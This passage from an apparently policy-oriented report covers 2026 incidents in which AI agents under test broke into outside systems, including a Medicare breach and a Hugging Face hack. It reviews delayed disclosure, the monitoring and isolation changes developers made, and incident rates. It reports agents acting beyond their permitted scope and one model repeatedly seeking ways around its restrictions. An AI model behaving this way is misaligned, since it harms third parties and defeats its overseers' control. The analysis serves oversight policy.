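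The Medicare case also gives no support for leaving precautions to the developer. OpenAI documented the June breach only in August, after a retrospective review. It told the Australian government on 10 September by emailing an inbox for tip-offs from the public, where staff noticed the message the next day. At a parliamentary hearing in Sydney, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said the response "was not good enough". He explained that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

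### What the developers changed

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for its latest models intended for release and moved staff to security and alignment work. Its largest planned reinforcement learning training run was still on hold when it published its report on 26 August. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day it first saw signs of the problem. An AI-generated summary in OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) also mentions a temporary halt in training.

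The lasting changes have several different triggers.

| Change | What triggers it |
|---|---|
| OpenAI bars direct and indirect internet access and runs code in separate virtual machines | High-risk or untrusted work |
| OpenAI monitors the model's reasoning in training and tests that use tools | A model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol |
| OpenAI extends that monitoring to every use with tools | A model in the more capable Astra class |
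| OpenAI restricts outgoing connections and sets a minimum level of monitoring | None: it covers all research environments |
| Anthropic expands its monitoring of test records and checks its suppliers more rigorously | Evaluations, including those run by outside firms |
| Irregular plans to recheck its fictional names | Each evaluation, before every run |

OpenAI also expects staff to pause an activity after the most severe alerts unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. That rule would have changed the 27 June decision if the alert had counted as severe. It gives skilled people less discretion when they are most likely to want to carry on.

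OpenAI also promised to review how it identifies higher-risk outside tests and how it agrees on their scope, isolation, monitoring and stopping conditions. Section 413 would have a hirer put much the same things in the contract.

The developers were free to choose their own precautions, and they tied the strictest ones to the danger of the work or the model and applied lighter ones to everything else. None of the published changes relaxes a precaution for a more skilled team. This supports making danger the main trigger for safety obligations, but not the only one. The rule for high-risk work might have missed the Medicare research, because it looked harmless. The monitoring rule would have covered it if the model was capable enough, but OpenAI has not said publicly which model it was.

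The changes came after the accidents and remain voluntary, and each company decides what counts as high-risk. Although Meta had blamed Irregular, a letter published in August questioned Meta's own containment and how it authorises tests with reduced safeguards (Office of Senator Blunt Rochester, 2026). The same questions are worth asking of any developer that gives a contractor a model without its usual safeguards.

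### How far the evidence goes

Most public information about these cases comes from the companies involved, and their accounts do not always match. Irregular writes that the problem originated in a single test scenario, while Anthropic says its three incidents involved three different scenarios. The Record reports that Irregular did not say how many incidents there were in total. Google learned of its cases in late July but confirmed them publicly only in September, after the *Wall Street Journal* had reported them. Google thought disclosure was unnecessary because the model had not damaged the companies.

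The outside investigation at OpenAI was narrow too. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the investigators to examine only events from 7 to 13 July, which leaves out the warnings of May and June. METR has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents, including whether particular training runs encouraged the behaviour. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

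There is also no good count of the tests that went well. Anthropic had intrusions in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, and Irregular puts its rate below one in 10,000 advanced simulations. These rates suggest that the risk per run was small, but the developers do so many runs that several break-ins still happened. The figures cover only some tests at some companies, and only the intrusions that reviewers found.

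Successes also get less attention. IT Brief New Zealand describes how OpenAI cut off access to another internal model that kept looking for ways around its restrictions during a limited, monitored rollout. The company then studied the failures, rebuilt parts of its monitoring and restored access under tighter limits, as a competent developer should. Anthropic found all three of its incidents within a day of starting its review, while the two victims it initially managed to reach had noticed nothing.

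Skill therefore seems to have helped the developers find and repair their failures more than prevent them. The developers still did not tell people promptly. By the time of the Sydney hearing, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents in which its agents had acted in unintended ways, and Kwon agreed that the Medicare breach might never have become known without the company's email. Australia is considering compulsory reporting of AI-related security incidents, which OpenAI said it would welcome.

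Nobody has comparable figures for less skilled developers. They might have had far more break-ins with the same models and tests, or just as many without noticing. Many of them would not have run such tests.
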